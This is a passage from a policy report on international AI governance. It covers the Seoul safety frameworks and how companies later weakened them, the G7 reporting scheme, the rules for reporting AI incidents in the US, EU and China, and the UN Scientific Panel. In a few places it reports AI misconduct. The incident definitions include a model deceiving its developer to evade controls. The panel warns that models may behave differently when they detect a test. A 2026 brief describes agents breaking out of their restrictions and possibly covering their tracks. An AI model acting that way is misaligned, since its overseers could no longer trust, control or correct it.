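The Paris summit suggests, however, that signing a declaration can have consequences. The Trump administration could have signed the Paris statement and ignored it, but it refused to sign, and Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against "excessive regulation". Britain also refused, saying that the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Both governments evidently thought that the wording could matter later.

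### Principles that anyone could accept

The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019, and the G20 endorsed them a month later, according to the ITU's *Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. The principles include respect for human rights and people's ability to challenge decisions made by AI. It is difficult to show that any government changed how it treated its citizens because of them.

The OECD's definition of an AI system has had a clearer effect. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both use nearly the same wording as the OECD. This is a real but modest example of shared terms (level 2), and it took about five years. It happened without negotiation between Washington and Beijing, because European lawmakers needed a definition and a respectable one was available.

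Sceptics' best example is UNESCO's recommendation on AI, which all 193 member states, including China, adopted in November 2021. It says that governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, yet China still runs one of the world's largest systems of camera surveillance with facial recognition. UNESCO has no power to stop this. It has helped dozens of countries assess how ready they are for AI, but only at their governments' invitation. The United States was outside UNESCO in 2021, rejoined in 2023 and announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

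### What the Seoul companies promised and published

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments provide the best evidence on whether voluntary promises change behaviour. Sixteen companies signed in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, as well as three Chinese companies: Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure and manage severe risks from its models. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. If a company could not keep the risk below its threshold, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The companies agreed to publish the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according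 to the law firm Freshfields.

Many signatories met the deadline at the last minute. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, and the Paris summit opened on the 10th. But the Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not fully kept their commitments.

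Twelve of the twenty companies eventually published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, names the other eight. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers only AI that runs on its devices. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the three Chinese companies had published nothing. The total was still twelve in December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and had not changed by September 2026, so the remaining companies seem to have faced no pressure after the deadline.

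Publishing a framework therefore became a common practice (level 3) among American frontier developers but not among Chinese ones. This gap is serious because several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed the Seoul commitments. Chinese companies have made similar promises to each other at home, and METR lists an article from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that compares those promises with the Seoul text. However, foreign regulators can't examine frameworks that companies haven't published.

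### How good are the frameworks?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18 percent. Nine companies scored zero on looking for risks not yet identified. None promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference.

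The reviewers work for SaferAI, which helped write the standard they applied, and the standard is demanding for such a young industry. They also judged documents rather than conduct, so a company's safeguards could be better or worse than its framework describes. But they found that a company that copied the best existing practice on every point would score 54 percent, three times the median, so the strictness of the standard does not fully explain the low scores.

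Companies can also change what they promised. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute study, compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it out of the framework. For example, Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that made research progress about twice as fast as in 2020–2024. It later changed this to progress "substantially" faster than "historical rates", which is much harder to test, and announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

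The 75 percent figure alone makes the overall change look worse than it was. The companies also added 173 new commitments, a third of them in one revision by Meta. With these included, additions and improvements slightly outnumber weakenings and removals. However, these counts don't measure how much each commitment matters, and a new commitment to publish a report may not make up for the loss of a commitment to stop.

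Readers often had trouble finding out what had changed. In the revisions that companies explained publicly, 64 percent of significant changes could not be clearly identified from the company's explanation, and weakened commitments were more likely to go unmentioned than strengthened ones. xAI explained none of its four revisions. Language models did much of the study's coding, and Zhu was the only human who coded the changes independently. Two other models checked a sample and also found that more than three-quarters of changes weakened a commitment, so that result looks fairly solid, although whether an explanation was clear is harder to judge.

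### The promise to stop

Companies have been least willing to make firm commitments to halt work on a dangerous model. In December 2025, nine of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, according to METR. But Stelling and colleagues found that most of them used phrases such as "may consider", and that executives usually kept the final decision. Anthropic then removed its promise to pause unilaterally from the third version of its policy. It explained its reasons at length, but the new policy is hard to reconcile with what the company agreed to in Seoul.

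This fits the two games described earlier. A company gives up little by publishing a framework, even if its competitors publish nothing. It could lose its lead by halting development, so it has a reason to make that promise depend on what the others do. Several frameworks already include such conditions. Google DeepMind's lets the company weigh how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models, and Meta's strictest threshold applies only if its model "uniquely" makes a catastrophe possible. If one company lowers its standards, others can lower theirs without breaking their rules.

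Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored them on what they had publicly disclosed about their behaviour. OpenAI scored 83 percent, but the average was 52 percent. For protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was only 17 percent. Companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their security, so they may protect weights better than their scores indicate, but outsiders can't tell.

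### Who reports under the Hiroshima code

Unlike the Seoul commitments, the G7's code of conduct for AI developers has an official body that collects reports. The G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the code, and the reporting scheme started in February 2025. By April, nineteen organisations from Japan, the United States, Germany, Canada, South Korea, Romania and Israel had filed reports, according to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*. The first round ended with 25 reports.

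Some of the reports are quite detailed. Amazon's is 23 pages long, Hitachi's is 18, and that of ABEJA, a medium-sized Japanese company, is 10 (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, 2026). All the reports follow the same seven headings, which include risk evaluation, security, incident management and research on safety. This makes companies easier to compare than they are under the Seoul frameworks, which each company designed for itself.

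The OECD found that the first 19 organisations all described several layers of safeguards, and that many tell users when they are dealing with AI. Companies selling to consumers often publish information about their models' limits, while those selling to businesses tend to share it only with clients. Disclosure about training data was inconsistent, and few companies had adopted watermarks or other technical ways to mark AI-generated content.

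These findings show what companies say they do. Each company vouches for the accuracy of its own report, and the OECD doesn't certify the contents, as CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* pointed out. The first participants told the OECD that reporting helped them coordinate internally and clarify who was responsible for what. That benefit is plausible, but these companies had volunteered, and there is no good evidence yet that reporting made any model safer.

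In May 2026, the OECD simplified the scheme to attract smaller firms, and more than 50 organisations pledged to report. The published list (OECD, 2026) includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, as well as a preparatory school and RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. Anthropic and Google, which had pledged to take part in the first round, were not on the new list at its launch, nor were Meta, xAI or any leading Chinese developer. Companies can report at any time, so some of these may still do so, but the scheme has so far attracted a wider range of organisations without covering all the leading AI developers.

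China's absence is unsurprising, because the code comes from a group of rich democracies and the scheme accepts only organisations from eligible jurisdictions. The seven headings contain little that is specific to democracies, so a forum that includes China could use most of the same questions, and Chinese companies would be able to answer them.

### Does the binding treaty work better?

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, though China has not signed. The Biden administration signed on the first day, but the United States has not ratified the convention, and the Trump administration is very unlikely to ask the Senate to approve it.

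The convention requires its members to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Members must give people ways to challenge harmful decisions, and must report their actions to a conference of all members. On paper, this is far more than any summit has achieved. But members don't have to apply the convention to national security, and each can decide how to deal with private companies, as long as it addresses the risks they create. A country could therefore comply without imposing the convention's rules directly on a frontier developer.

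The convention also needed only five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe states, but governments first have to get the text through their own parliaments. The companies that made commitments in Seoul began publishing frameworks within months. The convention is legally stronger but slower, and it has not yet proved useful for a technology that changes this quickly. It also does not bind the two countries where companies train most frontier models.

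### What would have happened anyway?

Sceptics can say that the declarations only described what governments and companies had already decided to do. This is largely true of the most careful companies. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before the Seoul commitments. These three would probably have had frameworks without any summit.

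The other nine companies published their frameworks after Seoul, most of them in the weeks around the deadline. Some might have followed their competitors eventually, but so many are unlikely to have chosen the same few weeks by chance. The commitments probably led several companies to publish frameworks, and to do so sooner, but could not ensure that the frameworks were strong.

The Bletchley summit gave Britain and the United States an occasion to announce their AI safety institutes and persuaded other governments to set up their own. Supporters often describe the institutes as the summit's main achievement, but Britain's grew out of a government taskforce that was already several months old, and the Biden administration was already preparing an executive order on AI. Some companies also agreed at Bletchley to let the British institute test their models before release, according to Computer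 Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

The American institute has outlasted the change of government, although the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It made testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as Tanner and colleagues reported. These agreements are probably the most useful lasting result of the period, since they let government experts examine models before public release. The arrangement is national and Washington controls it, which may be why it survived.

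Supporters of declarations can also cite laws. Yoshua Bengio said after Seoul that governments would need to back up the companies' promises with regulation, and two jurisdictions have since done so. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for breaking it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to give regulators a framework and report each update within five business days. Lawmakers in both places had an easier job because they could copy an existing type of document.

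The Seoul summit was only partly responsible for the AI laws that followed, which would probably have come in some form without it. The EU had agreed on the main points of its AI Act in December 2023, and a California senator proposed a bill requiring safety protocols in February 2024, three months before the summit. The Seoul commitments helped spread one model of what developers should document, so companies faced similar demands in California and Europe.

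Even so, the laws haven't yet stopped companies from changing their promises without clearly saying so. Zhu compared revisions before and after California's law took effect in January 2026. Companies failed to clearly identify 60 percent of their changes before the law and 67 percent after. The comparison covers only eight revisions, too few to show that the law made disclosure worse, but it gives no sign of improvement. Under California's law, a company must justify a change to its framework, but it can do so without listing every commitment it altered.

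### Which promises led to action

The best-kept promise was that companies would publish a framework before the Paris summit. It was easy to keep, and anyone could check it by looking at a company's website, so non-profits with no official powers could name the companies that broke it. By contrast, a government's promise to support trustworthy AI is almost impossible to check.

A deadline alone was not enough for the governments in Seoul. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, including the United States but not China, said they would work towards shared thresholds for severe risks in time for the French summit, but they produced none. France had moved the summit's focus to investment and public benefit, the American administration had changed, and no organisation was responsible for the work. The governments also had to agree on thresholds together, whereas each company could write its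 own framework.

Putting an organisation in charge helps mainly by making the results easier to compare. The OECD obtained reports in a common format and can analyse them every year, but it cannot make a company file again.

Companies also did better when they belonged to an industry group that worked on the same problem. In their study of the White House promises, Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. All six members have also published a safety framework, compared with six of the other fourteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments. The association issues guidance on writing these frameworks, which may have helped. But its members are also among the richest and most closely watched AI companies, so membership may not be the main cause.

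American and Chinese participation did not make follow-through more likely. Both governments signed the New Delhi declaration, but it required almost nothing. China stayed outside the G7 scheme, and none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments published the safety frameworks they had promised. These examples are too few to prove that including both powers weakens a promise, but they suggest that a declaration signed by both is worth less than it appears unless it also assigns someone a task.

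The Dialogue could apply some of this without a stronger mandate. For example, the 2027 consultations could ask each government to name an office that receives warnings about AI incidents, and the secretariat could publish a list of the governments that had named one by a fixed date. Neither the United States nor China would have to give up anything important, and it would be easy to see which countries were missing. Governments might still refuse to include even this request in a text agreed by consensus.

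Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, the year the Dialogue moves to New York. Companies at New Delhi made new voluntary commitments, including one to study how people use AI in practice, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. The Swiss hosts could seek more commitments, but it might be more useful to ask the eight remaining Seoul signatories for the frameworks they promised in 2024 and to ask the other twelve which commitments they have since dropped.

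## Can different regulatory systems be made to work together?

Countries could coordinate without a new agreement if their existing AI laws worked together. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, a facilitator in Geneva compared this to travelling with a laptop, which can run on any country's plugs and voltage with an adapter. The comparison is a little too hopeful, because every socket supplies electricity, whereas the EU, the United States and China regulate AI to prevent different kinds of harm.

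### What the EU, American and Chinese rules protect

The EU's AI Act sorts AI mainly by how people use it and puts heavier duties on riskier uses. A senior official of the EU's data protection authority told the Geneva session that the law protects health, safety, privacy and other fundamental rights. Its high-risk category includes AI for hiring, education, credit decisions and policing. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported. The duties for AI inside products such as medical devices start in August 2028. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, which the EU did not postpone.

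The U.S. federal scheme is voluntary and mostly concerns cybersecurity. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Tanner and colleagues point out that the federal institute that normally works on measurement and standards has only a consulting role. The order aims to protect national security and America's lead in AI. It doesn't require anyone to report an AI incident.

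California, New York and Illinois have binding laws on "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident in which a frontier model helps kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaped control. California's law took effect in January 2026. The other two start on 1 January 2027, although Illinois delays some duties until 2028, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The federal government has tried to stop states from contradicting its lighter policy, so the American rules don't fit together especially well either.

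In China, several state agencies regulate AI services and what they produce. Companies must register certain algorithms and label AI-generated content. Since 2023, providers of generative AI have been responsible for their models' output and have had to submit models for a "content security" test before release, according to the news site Domino Theory. It describes the rules as largely protecting people vulnerable to fraud or manipulation, such as children and the elderly. But the rules also require algorithms to promote "Core Socialist Values", which protects the Communist Party's control over political speech. A speaker from the safety organisation Concordia AI said in Geneva that China is now adding safety guidelines and binding standards for AI agents.

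### Who has to report a serious incident

Incident reporting is a good test of interoperability because all three systems have some version of it. The Chinese entries below come from the 2023 interim measures on generative AI and from general cybersecurity incident rules that have been in force since November 2025.

| Rules | What counts | Who reports | To whom | How fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
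| California | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York, from 2027 | Much the same | Much the same | An office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Much the same | Much the same | State emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours |
| U.S. federal order | No reporting duty | Nobody | Nobody | No deadline |
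| EU, most capable general-purpose models | "Serious incidents" | Providers of the models | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| EU, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | Providers of the systems | National market surveillance authorities | Usually 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
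| China, generative AI | Illegal content | Service providers | Relevant authorities | Promptly |
| China, computer networks | Cyber security incidents above a set size | Operator of the affected network | Internet regulator, or sector regulator and police for critical infrastructure | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

The American definition is narrow. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a critical safety incident means one of the following:

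- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person is injured or killed as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone is injured or killed.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can count before anyone has been harmed. The EU's definition is much broader. For example, a hiring system that unlawfully rejected women could cause a serious incident under the EU's definition, but not under California's. However, the EU duty for high-risk systems probably won't have much effect before December 2027, because it depends on the postponed rules that define those systems.

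Suppose an agent running on an American company's publicly available model gets out of control and copies patient records from hospitals in Los Angeles, Munich and Shanghai, but nobody is hurt. The developer probably wouldn't have to tell California, unless the model had also deceived the company. It would probably have to tell the EU's AI Office, because exposing patient records violates the right to privacy. In China, the Shanghai hospital, as the network operator, would have to report the breach, but only if it was large enough. EU and Chinese authorities could therefore receive reports of the same event from different organisations.

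Now suppose the agent also shuts down the hospitals' computers, a patient in Los Angeles dies, and everyone discovers this at noon on 1 March 2027. The Shanghai hospital would have to report by 1 p.m. if China classed it as critical infrastructure, and otherwise by 4 p.m. If the developer had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, it would have until 3 March, because the code asks for a report within two days when critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. The developer would have until 4 March in New York and Illinois, and until 16 March in California.

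If the agent was still endangering patients, all three American states would require a warning within 24 hours. But the developer could warn the police or another public safety agency, so the office that collects incident reports might not hear of it immediately. The deadlines can also start at different times. California's runs from the discovery of an incident, whereas New York's can start once the developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief", as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes.

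### What a common form could carry

California and New York will soon use nearly the same form for reporting AI incidents. Both ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. The EU's draft template for high-risk systems has five sections, including administrative details and data about the system (OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*).

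A common form could easily cover basic facts such as the model and version, what happened, who was harmed, whether the danger continues and how to stop it. A developer could fill it in once and send it to every authority that needed it. The form could build on the OECD's common framework for AI incidents, which the EU wants its own reporting to match, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. China isn't in the OECD, but its regulators could use the same fields.

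The reasons an incident qualifies would still have to differ, because each law has its own test. Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys told the Geneva session that his company had tried to build an AI model to match up different countries' rules and found it harder than expected. For example, "transparency" in one international standard means a model can be explained, while in the EU's AI Act it means having logs and other evidence. The general aims are similar, but companies have to match each underlying requirement separately.

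A common form also doesn't ensure that a report reaches another country. California's reports are exempt from public records requests. The statute lets officials share them with the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments (Counsel Stack). Even the versions lawmakers receive may leave out what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). New York's office can share reports with "other governmental entities" at its discretion, which might leave more room for sharing them abroad. Otherwise, a regulator in Nairobi would have to wait for a yearly summary with the companies' names removed. These summaries start in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

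Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a full account of how an agent broke into a hospital would help anyone who wanted to do it again. Governments could divide the form into a short warning to share and a confidential part. The warning would say which model was involved and how to block it, which is what a hospital in another country needs to know. As in the warning game, governments would share the warning more readily than the full form because it reveals less.

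The current forms also leave out the people who were harmed. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, argued in Geneva that reports should identify them so that they can get a remedy. Members of the public can report incidents in California and New York, but officials only have to review reports from developers.

### Costa Rica's proposal for 2027

Paula Bogantes Zamora of Costa Rica, who co-chaired the Geneva session, proposed "minimal viable interoperability" before the Dialogue meets again. Chatham House, which supports the idea, calls it "minimum viable interoperability". It has five parts:

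- shared terminology
- comparable ways of classifying risk
- consistent documentation
- incident reports that work across borders
- methods for testing models in many languages

Countries could phase these in according to their capacity and might later recognise each other's tests, audits and certificates. Bogantes Zamora said the world needs "a common way to prove" that countries are following AI principles, rather than more principles.

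The second session opens on 3 May 2027, and nobody has the job of producing shared terms, an incident form or multilingual tests. A short list of terms and a draft form still seem achievable, because governments can start from existing documents. Testing in many languages is also promising. Latvia told the first session that its language has only two million speakers and requires several times more tokens (the units of text that models process). Better tests for such languages would help many countries.

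Classifying risk will be harder. An adviser to the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry said that the same model could be high-risk in one country, lightly regulated in a second and subject to registration in a third. The thresholds for frontier models also differ. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while the American state laws start at 10²⁶. The developer of a model between the two thresholds would have extra duties in the EU but not in California.

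However, governments could work together without identical categories by publishing a crosswalk, a table that shows which requirements in one system correspond to those in another. Tech Policy Press' *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability* criticizes the lack of an official crosswalk between the major regimes. Japan is working with Southeast Asian countries on a crosswalk between the G7's Hiroshima framework and theirs, and a Japanese adviser said they had found far more similarities than gaps. Both frameworks are voluntary, though, so this is probably easier than matching two laws that carry fines.

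Mutual recognition is the most ambitious part of making regulatory systems work together. American states offer a legal model. Each can accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own, as long as the federal rule is equivalent or stricter, and can withdraw that acceptance if the rule weakens. A country could write a similar clause for foreign rules, but it would still need experts to judge whether the other system worked. As Pakistan's delegate said in Geneva, "A nation cannot trust what it cannot assess." Many governments don't have such experts.

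### What technical standards bodies can do

Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the ITU do much of the detailed work. An IEC representative told the Geneva session that standards turn legal principles into practical tools that governments can use in regulation. Each country has one IEC member, and members decide by consensus.

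The United States and China already work together on the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. An American organisation runs its secretariat, and China is a member. The committee has published a standard that defines basic AI terms and another on how organisations should manage AI. This is real coordination at level 2, and it didn't need a summit. But the standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and they take years to write. The EU delayed its high-risk duties partly because the European standards that companies needed weren't ready.

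Companies can establish a common practice (level 3) much faster when there is commercial demand, but safety features may come later. The Model Context Protocol, an open specification that lets AI systems connect to other software, took about 18 months to become the usual way of doing this. The chief executive of Credal AI, a software company, told the session that it spread because it solved a problem for developers and came with working code. He also admitted that it initially lacked proper rules for deciding what an AI system was authorised to do, so developers had to add them later.

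Weather forecasting is one example of long-lasting technical cooperation between governments. The head of the World Meteorological Organization said that countries have exchanged weather data for more than 150 years, and that forecasters can check their predictions against what happened. Cooperation on AI incidents is harder because reporting one, unlike sending a storm warning, can embarrass the country that does it.

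### The Carolina Principles

On 2 September 2026, ministers from all the G20 members, including the United States and China, endorsed *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). The non-binding principles call on governments to apply existing rules for each sector where possible, write new ones only to fill gaps, and consider what people lose when useful technology arrives late. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) described them as a win for the Trump administration and Silicon Valley.

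The G20 ministers gave some support to interoperability. They favoured voluntary cooperation between countries and standards, including international ones, that specify a result but leave the method open. In a separate statement issued the same day, they said that AI could help countries compare standards and safety data and avoid duplicate testing. Costa Rica's supporters could quote both texts to American and Chinese officials.

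But neither power had to change anything. The principles never mention artificial intelligence or safety by name, and they stress national sovereignty and flexibility. The Star reported that they call for avoiding new regulatory bodies, but the text contains no direct call to do so. The EU and China both have AI-specific rules, and each can claim that its own fill a gap. The principles are therefore better evidence of shared language than of converging laws.

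### Does technical work escape politics?

Chatham House says that Costa Rica's five measures are "technical, not overtly political" and that countries can build them despite rising tension. This is partly true, since American and Chinese experts agree on standards, and a date or model number is the same in any legal system. New York amended its law to bring it closer to California's, which shows lawmakers can align rules deliberately. But both states regulate the same companies and wanted to prevent the same disasters.

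The claim that different regulatory systems can work together is weakest on the meaning of "safety". If a chatbot accurately described the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, a Chinese provider might have to report this as illegal content, while an American developer would have nothing to report. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so a translated reporting form could hide the disagreement. Pakistan asked the Geneva session who defines safety and in whose interest, and Brazil said that safety was also a political, social and developmental matter.

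Choosing what to measure can also be political. Buolamwini said that people from the global majority, meaning most of the world outside Europe and North America, often made up less than 5 percent of benchmark data. A system could pass such a test and still work poorly for most of its users. The country that writes the test may also favour its own companies, and the White House already accuses Chinese firms of trying to shape standards for facial recognition.

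Secrecy is another obstacle. The American test for covered frontier models is classified, so other governments can't adopt it or compare their results with it. The United States has good reasons to keep the details of a hacking test secret, and China would probably do the same. A shared test of dangerous cyber abilities is therefore much less likely than a shared test of, for example, how well models work in Swahili.

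Technical work makes the most progress when it doesn't try to resolve these disagreements. A shared reporting form, for example, should record that an AI agent entered a hospital's network and let each country decide whether that was a "safety incident". Governments could probably agree on such a form even if they never agreed on a definition of safety.

This route can reliably reach level 2, and can reach level 3 where regulators or companies use the same forms and tests. Shared use is most likely among countries outside the rivalry, though American and Chinese companies may also adopt the forms and tests because they sell to those countries. This route can't produce reciprocal commitments (level 4) without a political decision, because a common form doesn't oblige any government to send it. But it could supply the definitions and paperwork that the U.S.–China incident channel still lacks.

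## Can a UN scientific panel give rivals a common view of the risks?

A shared form would let regulators describe an AI incident in the same words, but they could still disagree about how worried to be. The Scientific Panel's job is to give every government the same account of what researchers know about AI, including its dangers. It is the UN's main attempt at shared evidence (level 2), and the United States opposed the panel before its first meeting.

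### How the panel works

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel during a five-week application period in autumn 2025, according to the UN. The Secretary-General chose 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years, until February 2029. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation, and none may work for the UN. The United States and China have two members each. Members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from governments. They elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

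The panel reviews existing research and does not run experiments. It writes one report a year for the Dialogue and can also publish shorter thematic briefs on subjects it considers pressing. In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel can therefore report that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, but it cannot recommend that governments pass a law requiring outside tests.

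Governments left most of the panel's procedures open. Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that they could not agree on detailed rules and settled for a vague resolution. The Group of 77, for which Oweke had negotiated, wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The panel has had to decide for itself how to select evidence, review drafts and handle disagreements.

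### The vote on its members

In February 2026, the United States demanded a General Assembly vote on the Scientific Panel, though the Assembly appointed members of another UN body without a vote at the same meeting. The Assembly voted 117 to 2 in favour, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia all voted in favour, Newsday reported.

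The American delegate objected on grounds of sovereignty. She said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. She did not criticize the scientists on the panel. Since the panel can't regulate anything, she was objecting to what its reports might lead to.

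Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of Russia's nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives no reason for Paraguay's or Tunisia's vote. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Neither the United States nor China used the occasion to ask for more research on the dangers of frontier AI.

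### What the preliminary report found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting. By then, its members had met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online.

The panel concluded that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. Government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share, and some models may detect when they are being tested and behave differently. The panel called AI agents a "step change" for governance because they act in the world with little supervision, and it found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

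The report is more positive about AI built for a single task. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and this prevented blindness because clinics were ready to treat the patients it identified. But many systems work badly outside the major languages. In Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, a machine translation for a patient described the antibiotics they had received as "intravenous insecticides."

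The panel counted about 40 types of governance instruments, from laws to company codes. It found them fragmented, concentrated at the corporate level and rarely tested for their real effects. Some have no measurement tools, and others have tools that cover only inputs such as spending. The panel did not say how many of the instruments are voluntary. Although binding laws exist, developers set their own thresholds for holding back a dangerous model, and no outsider routinely verifies them. The panel concluded that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill", which fits companies' record on the promises they made in Seoul.

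The panel also came close to describing the slowdown game when it wrote that quick, coordinated action on shared standards could avoid a "race to the bottom" between companies and between countries. American and Chinese scientists both put their names to the report, but it represents only a "broad consensus", and no member had to endorse every point. The report therefore doesn't show that the two groups agree on that sentence.

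Some passages will have confirmed Washington's suspicions. The panel assumes that the UN is the leading global forum for cross-border risks of this scale. It also comes very close to making a recommendation when it calls a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists.

The report also defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that this leaves out the people who design and train them. Adding a new definition also makes it slightly harder to agree on shared terms, because Europe's lawmakers had already borrowed the OECD's.

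### The brief on AI agents

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around their restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. The panel published its first thematic brief on these events on 21 September. The brief draws on disclosures from both companies, an investigation by METR and wider research.

The panel considered two explanations. The simpler is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying is that the way companies now train agents can give them aims nobody intended, which they may pursue by deliberately breaking safety rules and covering their tracks. If so, better network security would not be enough, because a more capable agent could plan around it. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026),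 Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. It reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, without recommending any. Its best argument for international cooperation is that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

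China's state news agency, Xinhua, covered the brief the same day. Its *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) repeated the panel's warning that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security". Beijing could easily publicise this because both companies were American. A brief on an escape from a Chinese laboratory would be a much better test of whether China accepts the panel's evidence.

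### Is the panel independent?

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, say that the panel has not shown that it is independent of either companies or governments. They don't claim that anyone has captured it. Their complaint is that readers have to take its independence on trust:

- The report names the donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions.
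- It contains no declarations of individual members' interests.
- It presents a smooth consensus, although part of the panel's job is to document disagreements.
- It warns against relying on developers' own tests, then draws many of its claims about AI's abilities from developers and groups close to them.

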